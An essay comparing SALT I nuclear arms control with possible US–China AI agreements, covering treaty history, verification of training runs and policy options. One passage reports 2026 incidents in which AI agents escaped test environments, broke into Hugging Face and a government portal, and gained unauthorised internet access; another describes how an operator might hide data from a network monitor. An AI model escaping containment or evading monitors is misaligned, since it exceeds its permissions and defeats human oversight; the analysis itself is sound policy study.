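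American planning followed this pattern to some extent. In *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of the Pentagon official Paul Nitze, Wilson writes that the United States meant its new three-warhead Minuteman III missile to overwhelm any Soviet defence. American war plans also called for massive attacks on the Moscow system at the start of a nuclear war, according to Unredacted's *Declassified SAC History Indicates Massive Nuclear Strikes Planned Against Soviet Anti-Missile Sites* (2017). The defences around Moscow thus gave the US Air Force more targets.

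The argument is weaker for a defence that protects missile silos rather than cities. If A used interceptors to save some of the 800 missiles it would otherwise lose, B's cities would be no safer and B would have less reason to strike first. Nitze supported missile defence partly for this reason. But the other side could fear that radars built to protect silos would later help protect the whole country.

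### What changed by 1972?

The Soviet Union caught up with the United States in the number of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). McNamara had capped the Minuteman, the main American ICBM, at 1,000, while the Soviet force grew from fewer than 600 ICBMs in 1967 to about 1,000 in 1969 and about 1,500 in 1972. A freeze in 1967 would have kept the Soviet Union behind the United States. In a 1968 report, transcribed in *Moscow Sees Nuclear Parity* (2016), the broadcaster Bill Downs argued that the Kremlin would talk only because it now felt equal. The same build-up made Washington keener to negotiate. Wilson thinks the Americans became serious about arms control because of the SS-9, a very large Soviet missile that seemed designed to destroy Minuteman silos.

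Test-ban negotiators had argued for years about inspectors, but satellites made it possible to count missiles without them. A silo takes many months to build and is hard to hide from a camera overhead. In March 1967 President Johnson said in Nashville that space photography alone was worth ten times what the whole space programme had cost, because it showed how many missiles the enemy had.

American plans for missile defence gave Moscow a reason to negotiate. On 27 June 1968, three days after the Senate refused to delay Sentinel, Gromyko announced that the Soviet Union was ready to discuss both offensive and defensive missiles. President Richard Nixon replaced Sentinel with Safeguard, a plan for 12 sites that would protect missile fields first. Safeguard survived a Senate vote in August 1969 only because the vice president broke a tie. *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr,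 2001) shows that Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, hoped to trade Safeguard for limits on Soviet missiles.

Scientists had been discussing the argument for years at the Pugwash conferences, which brought together researchers from both sides, and in a related US–Soviet study group. American physicists told senior Soviet colleagues that an attacker could defeat missile defences with fairly simple countermeasures, and that the defences would provoke a larger build-up. Physics Today's *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers* describes a letter in which Soviet scientists later recalled these talks. According to Physics Today's *Arms control physics*, two of the Soviet scientists, Lev Artsimovich and Mikhail Millionshchikov, helped persuade their government.

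In a 1972 report for the Soviet Academy of Sciences, Millionshchikov listed six agreements that he traced to Pugwash proposals, including both SALT agreements, though he belonged to the movement himself. The report appears in a presentation at the ICTP, a physics centre in Trieste. Kubbig (1998), who studied previously neglected sources, found that Pugwash mattered as a place to communicate but had clear limits. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, a case study on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a strong case for Pugwash's influence, though its author doubts that the treaty depended on it.

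Satellites were probably the most necessary of these causes, because the Soviet Union still refused on-site inspection and Washington would not have accepted a limit it couldn't check. But the United States had operated such satellites since 1960, so they don't explain the timing. The approach of parity explains it better, since it made a freeze acceptable to Moscow and attractive to Washington.

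Safeguard's importance is easier to overstate. The Soviet Union had agreed in principle to talks in early 1967, before the United States had decided to build any missile defence. By August 1970 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) thought the Soviet Union had scaled back its plans to defend Moscow, probably because it realised that a determined attack could defeat the system. Soviet engineers could have reached that conclusion without American physicists. Pugwash may have helped Soviet leaders accept that even a working defence could be dangerous, but this is the hardest of the four influences to prove.

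The Vietnam War did not prevent an agreement, though Kosygin had described it as an obstacle. Nixon ordered the mining of North Vietnam's main harbour less than three weeks before he signed the agreements in Moscow. Sokov thinks the talks survived because Nixon chose to limit the war's effect on relations with the Soviet Union.

### How SALT began

On 16 August 1968, Johnson's advisers had a proposal ready under which neither side would start building ICBM launchers after 1 September or have more than 1,200 of them. Four days later Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia, and Johnson left office before talks could begin. The delay may have weakened the eventual limits. The Soviet Union ended up with a ceiling of 1,618 launchers, although it might never have accepted 1,200. Also on 16 August, the United States carried out its first flight tests of missiles with multiple warheads, which became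 much harder to ban once the tests were complete.

The talks opened in Helsinki on 17 November 1969. The two chief delegates, Gerard Smith and Vladimir Semenov, drank champagne together while 220 foreign correspondents waited for news, according to Time's *Smiles and Suspicion at SALT*. In his message to the opening session, archived by the American Presidency Project, Nixon warned that "no one can foresee" the outcome. In the first round, the delegations explained their views on nuclear forces without committing to proposals.

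They soon disagreed over what counted as a "strategic" weapon. The Soviet side wanted to include any weapon that could hit the other country's territory. This covered American fighter-bombers in Europe, which could reach Soviet cities, but not Soviet medium-range missiles aimed at Western Europe. The United States wanted to count only weapons that could fly between the two homelands. That definition excluded the fighter-bombers, though a bomb from an airfield in West Germany would do the Soviet Union the same damage as one from Nebraska. It also excluded the Soviet missiles most likely to kill West Germans. The dispute held up the talks through the winter of 1970–71.

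Soviet secrecy left some of the country's own negotiators poorly informed about its weapons. *Cold Dawn and the Mind of Kissinger* (Allison, 1974) recounts that Semenov, a deputy foreign minister, once confused the SS-9, a missile about 32 metres long, with the much smaller Minuteman (the Minuteman III was about 18 metres long). Nikolai Ogarkov, the senior Soviet military delegate, corrected him, then asked an American to stop talking so specifically about Soviet weapons because such matters "need not concern our civilian colleagues". Years later, a Soviet participant said that even top ambassadors hadn't known their country's military doctrine, according to a National Security Archive transcript. In a second transcript from the archive, another recalled that he used to try to learn from the Americans.

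For nearly a year, Kissinger negotiated secretly with Dobrynin in Washington. Raymond Garthoff, a member of the American delegation, told an interviewer for the National Security Archive that most of the delegation learned how far those talks had gone only in May 1971, when the governments announced the outline of a deal. The two sides would concentrate on an ABM treaty and add a partial limit on offensive missiles. This postponed the argument about aircraft in Europe.

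### What the early rounds produced

The talks first proved useful by correcting a mistaken American assumption about what the Soviet Union would demand. In January 1970 Kissinger thought the Soviet Union would probably want a limited defence against attacks by third countries, and Nixon wrote in the margin: "This is what they will insist on." In April the Americans offered an option restricting each side to defending its capital. Burr suspects that Nixon and Kissinger expected a refusal, which would have helped them persuade Congress to pay for more sites. The Soviet delegates were interested, and in August they confirmed that they would accept the option.

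The delegations also had to agree on what the words of a treaty would mean in English and Russian. According to Wilson, Nitze reported good progress on this in September 1971. The delegations had to define an ABM system broadly enough to cover future weapons such as lasers, and decide when an ordinary air-defence radar became part of a missile defence. Burr thinks Kissinger's occasional secret meetings could not have replaced this daily work.

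Sokov argues that delegations need to meet for weeks or months because a single statement rarely explains what the other side is worried about. The contacts may have built some confidence too. In an interview for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* (1986), Yuriy Lebedev, a Soviet military expert at SALT I, remembered a basic trust between the delegations. The talks also reduced some risks before they limited any weapons. SALT working groups prepared the 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents and another to put the Moscow–Washington hotline on satellites.

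### The agreements of May 1972

Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the ABM Treaty and the Interim Agreement on offensive weapons in Moscow on 26 May 1972.

| Subject | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ABM sites | 2, with up to 100 interceptors each | 2, with up to 100 interceptors each |
| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Launchers on submarines | Up to 710 | Up to 950 |
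| Modern missile submarines | Up to 44 | Up to 62 |
| Long-range bombers | No limit | No limit |
| Warheads per missile | No limit | No limit |

Each side had to retire older launchers to reach its highest submarine figure, so the totals could not exceed 1,710 launchers for the United States and 2,358 for the Soviet Union. The United States accepted the lower total partly because it had many more long-range bombers and a lead in multiple warheads. The Senate approved both agreements, but Senator Henry Jackson added a demand that any future treaty not leave the United States with lower limits than the Soviet Union.

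The ABM Treaty had no expiry date and barred either country from defending its whole territory. Each side could protect its capital and one missile field. In 1974 they cut this to one site each. The Soviet Union kept its defences around Moscow, and the United States kept its site at Grand Forks, North Dakota, which Congress soon closed.

These agreements were verified limits, the highest step on the scale of results, though neither side had to admit inspectors. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide weapons from them. The two sides also created the Standing Consultative Commission, where officials met privately at least twice a year to discuss suspected violations. In 1973, for example, the Americans asked about new Soviet silos that might hold extra missiles. The Soviets said they were launch-control centres, and later American observations supported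 this. The Soviets complained that shelters over Minuteman silos blocked the view from above, and the United States eventually changed its practice.

The commission was less useful when the text was vague. The Interim Agreement barred both sides from replacing light ICBMs with "heavy" ones, but the Soviet Union had refused to define "heavy". It then replaced many light missiles with the considerably larger SS-19. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* argues that Moscow left such terms undefined on purpose. If so, American negotiators had knowingly accepted the risk, since they had stated their own definition when they signed and the Soviets hadn't agreed to it.

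### Why the agreements left out multiple warheads

The most important omission was multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile attack several targets. When Nixon asked in November 1969 whether there would be "no game" without them, Smith replied that they were "about 70% of the issue".

Satellite photos showed how many silos there were, but not how many warheads each missile carried. Even inspectors might not have helped much. Nitze came to doubt that inspections would work after a Soviet delegate told him that technicians could replace multiple warheads with single ones shortly before a visit. Flight tests were easier to monitor from a distance, so a ban on testing offered the best chance of checking compliance.

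By then the United States had tested MIRVs and the Soviet Union hadn't. The American proposal would have banned testing and deployment but allowed production, and it required on-site inspection. Under this proposal, the United States could have stockpiled warheads that the Soviet Union was not allowed to develop. The Soviet counterproposal banned production and deployment but allowed testing, which would have let Moscow catch up.

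An American SALT participant told WGBH that senior Soviet officials later said they believed their government would have accepted a ban on testing. He also said the White House had refused to let the delegation offer a ban on production as well. Kissinger thought Moscow wasn't ready to agree. He may have been right, but he also had a reason not to find out whether Moscow would agree, because he had told Nixon in 1969 that a ban could weaken America's ability to retaliate.

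The freeze on launchers did not stop either country from adding warheads. By the late 1970s, the United States had roughly 6,600 warheads on fewer than 1,050 launchers, which held 550 Minuteman IIIs with three warheads each and 496 submarine missiles with about ten each. The Soviet Union also put MIRVs on its missiles, including the SS-18, which replaced the SS-9 and could carry up to ten warheads.

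### Did SALT only confirm existing plans?

Sceptics say that in 1972 both governments promised roughly what they already intended to do. The United States had stopped adding ICBM launchers in 1967. The 1972 limits let the Soviet Union finish the silos it had started and add missile submarines. Congress didn't want a dozen ABM sites, and Kissinger privately admitted that he had "no military rationale" for the American proposals to defend missile fields. The White House expected this criticism. *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), prepared for the Moscow summit, predicted complaints that the treaty left a "useless Washington defense that no one wants" and did nothing to reduce the Soviet threat. Wilson concludes that SALT I did not achieve its purpose of slowing the arms race.

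Supporters can point out that plans change. Nitze believed the Soviet Union wanted a much thicker defence of the whole country, while the CIA's evidence from Moscow suggested it didn't. If Nitze was right, the ABM Treaty prevented a large programme that would probably have led the United States to build still more warheads. Even if he was wrong, the limit of 100 interceptors removed much of American planners' uncertainty about how many the Soviet Union would have in several years. In the example of countries A and B, that kind of uncertainty is part of the reason A adds far too many warheads.

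In a Russian account of the arms talks, Nazarkin (2021) calls the 1972 agreements the first result of the US–Soviet dialogue. Later treaties reused the agreements' definitions and their protection for satellites. The ABM Treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

The sceptics are mostly right about offensive weapons, since the Interim Agreement limited launchers just as the number of warheads was becoming more important. They are less convincing about missile defence. Kissinger told members of Congress in June 1972 that the ABM Treaty reduced the incentive to keep deploying offensive weapons. It didn't reduce that incentive enough to prevent the MIRV build-up that followed, but a race in nationwide defences would have given both sides another reason to add warheads.

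## How far does the nuclear comparison hold for AI?

The 1972 limits applied to launchers that satellites could count and that the two governments owned. By contrast, private companies build most frontier AI, a finished model is a file that its holder can copy, and new models appear every few months. The nuclear record is useful for deciding how to prepare for negotiations, but it is a poor guide to what a limit on AI would look like or when the two governments might accept one.

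### The comparison as its users put it

Shortly before the Woodside summit, Henry Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison urged Biden and Xi to talk privately about AI arms control. In *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), they recalled that Washington and Moscow had competed for nuclear superiority, but both had wanted to keep nuclear weapons from other countries and terrorists, and to avoid starting a war by mistake. Kissinger and Allison thought the United States and China could find similar common ground while they were the only countries able to train the most advanced models.

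They didn't expect either country to stop developing AI. Calls for a pause, or for a world body with authority over AI, reminded them of nuclear proposals that had failed because no great power would give up a technology its rival might use. They also said AI differs from nuclear weapons in that companies lead its development, outsiders can't easily count it, and it changes too fast for long negotiations.

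The comparison has since become common. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby wants the United States and China to reach an agreement on AI safety as the superpowers did on nuclear weapons, according to The Wire China. But people also use the comparison to argue for racing. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) notes that in 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme like the one that built the first atomic bombs, with the goal of reaching advanced AI first.

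Some critics reject the comparison outright. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* calls it "conceptually flawed" as a basis for policy, mainly because AI has so many uses. Two experts argued in a 2026 Foreign Affairs essay, which the Azerbaijani news site Minval Politika republished in Russian, that the comparison makes nuclear diplomacy look more successful than it was. Kennedy predicted in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries would have the bomb within a decade, and treaties and inspectors are only part of the reason that just nine have it now. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their programmes under American pressure, Sweden and Switzerland were put off by the cost, and India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan built bombs anyway.

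### What outsiders can count

Some parts of AI are physical and some are not, so how well the comparison works depends on what a treaty would limit.

| In AI | Closest nuclear equivalent | What outsiders could count | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre | Missile silo | Large buildings that use a lot of power and cooling | What the chips inside are doing |
| Advanced chip | Uranium or plutonium | The output of a few manufacturers | Smuggled chips |
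| Training run | Nuclear test | Signs such as power use and, with the operator's help, network traffic | A run split among several sites |
| Model weights | Warhead | Almost nothing | Copies |

Model weights are the hardest to count because, unlike a country that has dismantled a warhead, a company that has deleted a model may still have a copy.

Nuclear negotiators also could count only what they could see. The 1972 freeze covered launchers, and both sides then put more warheads on each missile. A limit on computing power could fail similarly. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) points out that better training methods let a developer get more from the same computing power, and that a finished model can gain abilities by doing more computation when it answers. A company could obey a limit on training and still produce the kind of model the limit was meant to prevent.

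Inspectors can't measure an AI model the way they measured missiles. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, although the two had identical first stages, as Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* recounts. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring radiation from their warheads. No instrument can show what an AI model will do, so testers have to try tasks on it, and they may not think of the one that matters.

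### Owners, customers and the speed of change

An American president can order the air force to dismantle missiles, but private companies own the leading American AI models. Gibbons compares the president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons with the power of a few company heads to release models that could eventually harm millions of people. Shaw, Herzog and Potter write in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) that the leading laboratories can change global security faster than governments can design rules.

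Governments do have some power, however, as Washington's restrictions on Mythos showed. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* argues that the relevant organisations in both countries are still few and close to the state, and that model training does not yet have the network of subsidiaries and export routes that helped American firms get around trade restrictions. Having fewer companies would make a rule easier to apply, though each would still know more about its models than the officials supervising it.

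Commercial use doesn't rule out inspection either. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that civil nuclear material doesn't go into weapons. It carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a disarmament research centre in Sweden. But a single AI data centre may serve a bank, a drug company, an intelligence agency and an army on the same day, and an inspector looking for a forbidden training run could learn about all of these customers.

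Biology may therefore be a better comparison. Daley cites Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who note that a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. The treaty banning biological weapons still has no international inspection system, partly because countries disagreed over commercial secrets. Daley places large AI data centres between fermenters and missile silos, because they are easy to see but it is hard to tell what they are being used for.

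The pace of AI would also make any negotiation harder. ChinaTalk estimates that a new capability generally took about a decade to reach the battlefield in the Cold War, whereas new AI capabilities arrive every few months. McGuire writes that AI models double in capability every four months, though he doesn't say how he measures this. At that pace, models would become about 180 times as capable during talks as long as SALT, which took two and a half years.

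### How could inspectors check a training run?

Daley gives the example of an agreement between the United States and China to declare every training run above a certain amount of computation and to let monitors follow it. Daley uses this example because such an agreement would give each side warning of the other's progress without limiting either.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem into two parts. Inspectors must confirm that declared work is what the operator claims, and that nobody is doing undeclared work, either in a known data centre or a hidden one. The team, mostly from the RAND research institute, considers only work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. It proposes six sources of evidence:

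- security features inside the chips, which could record what they do;
- devices that intercept data travelling between chips;
- sensors that measure power use and similar signals;
- whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- each country's own intelligence agencies.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) sets out a detailed design for a monitoring device at the entrance to a data centre's network.

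1. All data entering or leaving the data centre pass through the device.
2. The device calculates a hash of each record, a short code that would change if the record changed. Inspectors receive the hashes, and the operator keeps the records.
3. Inspectors later choose some hashes at random, and the operator sends the matching records to a secure facility.
4. The facility checks the records against the hashes and repeats the declared computations. Inspectors learn whether everything matches but don't see the records.

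If one record in every 1,000 is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one, however much data the centre handles. With 1,000 checks, the chance is 63%. Inspectors can make thousands of these checks because each is a request for data, whereas in 1963 the superpowers were arguing over whether to allow three or seven visits a year.

An operator might try to smuggle out results by hiding them in the timing of messages or in unused parts of the messages' labels. The device would therefore change the timing and rewrite those parts. It would also let the operator confirm that inspectors receive only hashes.

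Nobody has built the device, although its designers think a small team of engineers could make a demonstration version in only a few months. It would stop the results of a secret run from leaving through the monitored cables, but it wouldn't stop the run itself. It would also rely on guards or sensors to make sure the building has no other connection. Repeating the computations is a separate unsolved problem, because the same model can give slightly different results when it runs twice.

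The design doesn't cover hidden data centres. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, treats proving that something isn't happening as a separate difficulty. Inspectors might ignore sites too small for a large training run, but progress in distributed training could let a developer combine several of them, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025).

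Baker and colleagues expect that, until researchers make much more progress, a determined government could get around the technical methods. Governments could use whistleblowers, interviews and spies sooner, but nobody knows how well these would work against a state that wanted to cheat. A Chinese engineer who reported a secret military project would take an enormous risk.

McGuire writes that any AI agreement with China would be impossible to verify. He is probably right for now about hidden sites, but his claim is too strong for declared sites, because researchers have plausible verification methods for those that they haven't yet tested.

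Better technology might not end disputes over inspection, though. Daley warns that records that reveal a forbidden run can also show how often a laboratory experiments or how quickly a country can gather computing power for a war. The inspected government then restricts access, which leaves the other side less certain. Opponents of the agreement use that uncertainty to demand closer inspection, which renews the dispute.

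Governments sometimes accept rules they can't check. The Alva Myrdal Centre found that nearly 40% of arms control agreements have no oversight. The Lima sentence is one such rule, but governments will probably want more proof of compliance before they accept a rule that slows their own AI companies.

### What does the gap between the two countries imply?

The Soviet Union accepted a freeze on missile launchers once it had about as many as the United States. If China takes the same view, it will refuse to limit its AI until it has nearly caught up.

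How far China is behind depends on the measure. McGuire estimated the gap at eight months in May 2026 but gave no method. Such a figure usually means that the best Chinese models perform about as well on tests as the best American ones did eight months earlier. At McGuire's rate of progress, a doubling every four months, the American models would be about four times as capable as the Chinese ones. A gap of 24 months, which he hopes tighter export controls could create, would make them 64 times as capable.

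The gap in computing power looks much larger. American companies control roughly 70% of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about 10%, according to another Foreign Affairs essay. McGuire expects China to produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American companies in 2026. The 2% is for new production, while the 10% also includes chips Chinese companies bought from abroad.

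None of these figures is a good equivalent of the missile count. A lead in test scores may be a poor guide to unreleased models, or to how well an army uses the models it has. Computing power measures what a country could do next. But the United States leads on all three, and a freeze at today's levels would preserve that lead.

The nuclear record shows that rivals can reach some agreements before parity. When the superpowers signed the test ban in 1963, the United States had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union. Moscow could accept the ban because it could keep building missiles and testing underground. By analogy, China would probably resist a limit on computing power now, but might accept a rule that both countries could follow without freezing their relative positions. For example, China Books Review's *Before parity* suggests that the two governments extend the principle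 of human control over nuclear weapons to biological threats that AI makes worse.

Parity may also matter less in AI because neither side knows where the race ends. By the 1970s each superpower could destroy the other, so extra missiles added relatively little. ChinaTalk calls it absurd to expect either country to restrain its AI voluntarily before progress reaches an obvious plateau. Daley adds that a leader who expects a lasting monopoly has little reason to accept even a requirement to declare training runs.

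American hawks disagree about what China wants. McGuire thinks Beijing will take limits on AI seriously only if it falls further behind. NIPP, a think tank near Washington, claims that Beijing already wants international limits because it is behind, and that it plans to cheat. In SALT, the stronger side became more eager to negotiate as its lead disappeared, which complicates both views. Washington may likewise show more interest in limits if China starts to catch up.

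### Have the incidents of 2026 worked as a warning?

McGuire rejects waiting for an AI equivalent of the Cuban Missile Crisis, because that would mean relying on a disaster bad enough to change Beijing's mind.

The OpenAI break-ins at Hugging Face and the Australian government portal were among several such incidents in 2026. Anthropic, Google and Meta also disclosed that advanced models had left their test environments and gained unauthorised access to the internet. The disclosures alarmed officials in Washington. But the Foreign Affairs essay on the nuclear comparison concludes that the incidents are unlikely, on their own, to create lasting pressure for strict oversight, because they did no large-scale damage and were far from most people's lives.

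The danger was much clearer in October 1962. Kissinger and Allison cite an American intelligence estimate that Soviet retaliation could have killed 62 million Americans even after a successful American first strike. Kennedy and Khrushchev feared the same event, and each knew that the other's next decision could cause it.

The AI incidents didn't set the two governments against each other. American agents escaped from American companies, so Chinese leaders could reasonably conclude that the United States needs better safeguards without seeing any reason to limit Chinese AI. The two governments also don't share a fear of one catastrophe. Baker and colleagues note that people still dispute whether AI is as dangerous as nuclear war, and Sullivan thinks China's leaders see losing control of AI as an abstract risk.

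The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline after the Cuban missile crisis. The AI incidents may have had a similar but smaller effect. Washington and Beijing agreed to set up their incident channel about two months after the Hugging Face break-in. Mythos had already brought the two governments back to the subject in the spring, so the break-in wasn't the original cause, but it gave officials a concrete example of something they might need to report.

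A worse incident might do more to make the two countries cooperate. Baker and colleagues cite the Cuban missile crisis and the international response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 as evidence that a great shock can make rivals cooperate quickly. But an AI disaster could easily do the opposite. If an escaped AI agent shut down a power grid in China, Beijing might suspect an American attack, and both militaries might demand more AI to defend themselves. Even if both leaders wanted an agreement, they might not trust one they couldn't verify, and verification tools take years to develop.

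### Which nuclear lessons apply to AI?

The main bargain of SALT, a fixed ceiling on things both sides could count, is the least useful part of the nuclear record for AI. A missile launcher in 1977 did much the same job as one in 1972, while a new chip can replace several old ones. Any figure in an AI agreement would need frequent revision, and a treaty without an expiry date, like the one on missile defences, would soon be out of date unless it allowed for such revisions. Companies would also have to change what they do, and a president can't make that happen just by signing an agreement.

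Nuclear powers are finding it hard to maintain treaties that limit their weapons. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) expresses doubt that such treaties will work among three major nuclear powers, and presents agreements on how AI affects nuclear weapons as more promising. McGuire is less hopeful because he thinks nuclear launch is probably the only military use of AI that the United States and China would both willingly forgo.

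Technical preparation is more useful because it doesn't depend on how much AI resembles a missile. Before working on the six sources of evidence, Baker studied nuclear inspections for this purpose in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). Daley's example is the Group of Scientific Experts, whose members spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the 1996 nuclear test ban treaty. Because AI researchers don't have that long, Daley suggests short rounds of tests, at first separate or unofficial, in which laboratories, chip makers, cloud companies and government agencies find out what a monitoring system detects, what secrets it leaks and how quickly it gives warning.

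The experts of 1958 had data from only one underground explosion. American and Chinese researchers should likewise expect their first estimates to change, and say so before diplomats base an agreement on them.

Both sides will need to define their terms as carefully as the SALT delegations did. If they agree to declare large training runs, for example, they will need to decide whether retraining an existing model counts, and whether a run counts if two companies each do half the work. An AI company could exploit a gap in these definitions much faster than the Soviet Union exploited the lack of a definition for "heavy" missiles in the 1972 agreement.

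Regular contact doesn't require parity or inspectors. In SALT, the Americans learned from it that they had misjudged what kind of missile defence Moscow would insist on. American officials could use the AI talks to find out whether their Chinese counterparts really consider the loss of control a distant problem, and Chinese officials could ask what American companies have changed since the break-ins. They would have to meet more often, because the 28 months between the Geneva and New York meetings were long enough for several generations of models to be released and replaced.

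## Should the two governments negotiate limits, exchange methods or only keep talking?

Few specialists who wrote about the AI dialogue in 2026 wanted the two governments to stop meeting, but there was disagreement about what the meetings should achieve. Some wanted a deal to restrain the most dangerous systems, others wanted engineers to compare safety methods, and others wanted talks without commitments. McGuire favored talking while making it harder for China to build advanced AI. Chinese experts mostly asked for narrow talks on equal terms.

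### Negotiated limits

The argument for limits is that competition discourages companies and countries from slowing down alone. A company that slows down to make its models safer may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a country that slows down may fall behind its rival. *Guardrails for the machine age*, an editorial published in Hong Kong's The Standard before the September summit, therefore proposes a binding accord. It would impose strict containment rules on models that improve themselves and require outside audits before companies release their most capable systems.

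The historian Niall Ferguson argues in *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History* (2026) that AI needs the kind of strategic doctrine and arms control that stabilised the Cold War. An essay in the magazine Persuasion calls for a global moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than humans. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who studied the talks for the research centre GovAI, describes Plan A, under which the two countries would declare their computing power and pause AI training by 2029.

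Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that the two governments don't need to trust each other to stop if they agree in advance on warning signs and on brakes they can enforce. For example, they might agree to halt work on any model that escaped from a test environment. But each side would have to be confident that the other had really stopped, and researchers haven't yet tested the methods that could show this.

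China also sees little reason to slow down. American companies expect AI systems to start building better AI systems (recursive self-improvement) and fear that humans could lose control of the process. Chan (2026) writes in *China is scared of AI* that Chinese companies are working on this too but think it is a long way off, partly because they have less computing power. A slowdown would keep them behind American companies to guard against a crisis they don't expect soon.

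Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, accepts that Beijing won't sign a deal that leaves it permanently behind, and proposes that Washington use the threat of "throttling" to get a deal that slows both countries. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, doubts that the subject is ready for this kind of bargaining. Asked at a Brookings event in October whether arms control was a suitable framework, he replied, "The short answer is no", and said the two countries saw the risks differently and lacked the data that negotiators would need (China Daily, *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue*, 2026).

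### An exchange of methods

MacCarthy and Schonander propose something much smaller in their July 2026 article for Brookings. Government specialists from both countries would meet regularly to explain how they test for a short list of dangers and try to reduce them. The list would include AI help with cyberattacks or with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and failures such as defective code that could damage critical infrastructure. Each government would then decide for itself what to do, without trading concessions.

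MacCarthy and Schonander take this idea from Sheehan (2026), who calls it "AI safety in parallel" in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*. They don't want the talks to aim for shared norms, let alone a treaty. Limits on releasing models might come up eventually, once regular contact had restored some trust.

Knight and Singer (2026), in *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, suggest that the two governments discuss how to look for dangers but not the details of what they find. Suppose both want to know whether a model makes it easier to produce a dangerous compound. Testers could ask people with different levels of training to make a harmless substitute in a secure laboratory, some with the model's help and some with only published papers, and compare their speed and accuracy. The governments could discuss how to secure the laboratory and which substitute to use,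 but would not share how they got the model to help.

The Cold War example in their article is one of shared safety technology, although the article is sometimes cited as a case for arms control. American scientists told the Soviet Union about ways to prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, including permissive action links, which are locks that stop anyone without the right code from arming a bomb. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws the lesson that contact between specialists can make such cooperation possible later. It also warns that the United States must take care not to advance Chinese AI while making it safer.

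That is harder with AI. A lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful, but a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. Knight and Singer would therefore discuss only external safeguards, such as content filters, and exclude anything that requires access to a model's inner workings. MacCarthy and Schonander would also discuss alignment, or ways to make a model do what its users intend, which carries a greater risk of improving the other country's models.

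Another difficulty is that China may have less to offer. Knight and Singer cite American government research in which a DeepSeek model accepted malicious instructions 12 times as often as leading American models. The number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety published each month rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026, according to figures from the research group Concordia AI in The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026). But only five of ten leading Chinese developers published safety results with any release in the past year.

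The Americans would probably give more than they received at first. They could still benefit, because anyone, including criminals in the United States, can download almost all Chinese models. MacCarthy and Schonander would have the Americans discuss how to secure such models but not press China to restrict them, since Beijing would see that as an attack on its industry. Casper is more hopeful, and thinks in *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* that both countries increasingly want oversight of the most capable downloadable models.

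They also rule out discussing Chinese access to the best American models, which Triolo calls "politically radioactive" in Washington. China Books Review would include it in the talks. In exchange for Chinese restraint, Anthropic's engineers would use Mythos to check selected Chinese firms' software.

Others object that exchanging methods is not enough. Singer (2026), in *The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain*, opposes a sweeping deal but warns that addressing only what the two sides can agree on today could leave them with policies that no longer fit the technology. Gilad Abiri, writing in the Chinese business magazine Caixin in November, pointed out that incident reports help only after something has gone wrong. He wants the governments' next discussions to cover what developers must do before they release a powerful system. The governments would then have to decide which tests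 should be compulsory, as well as compare them.

### Talk, but sign nothing

R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* supports talks but opposes binding commitments. The Washington think tank bases its case on two treaties.

In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited the tonnage of their battleships. Their navies planned around the limits for about a decade. When Japan withdrew in 1934 and began building freely, the other countries had fleets designed for limits Japan no longer followed. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history.

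R Street thinks AI presents both dangers, because it has no equivalent of tonnage to count and because a research programme that complies with a treaty looks the same as one that violates it.

The biological example is weaker than it looks because President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, before the treaty existed. The United States therefore didn't give up weapons because of the treaty that it would otherwise have built. The naval treaty also worked for some years, by R Street's own account, and the other members knew when Japan left. These cases are good reasons to avoid limits that nobody can check, but they don't show that every agreement is dangerous. A signed agreement on how to report an incident, for instance, wouldn't restrict what American companies build.

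R Street wants crisis channels and voluntary norms, which is close to what the governments announced in September. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) describes those steps as confidence-building measures rather than arms control.

### Talks under pressure

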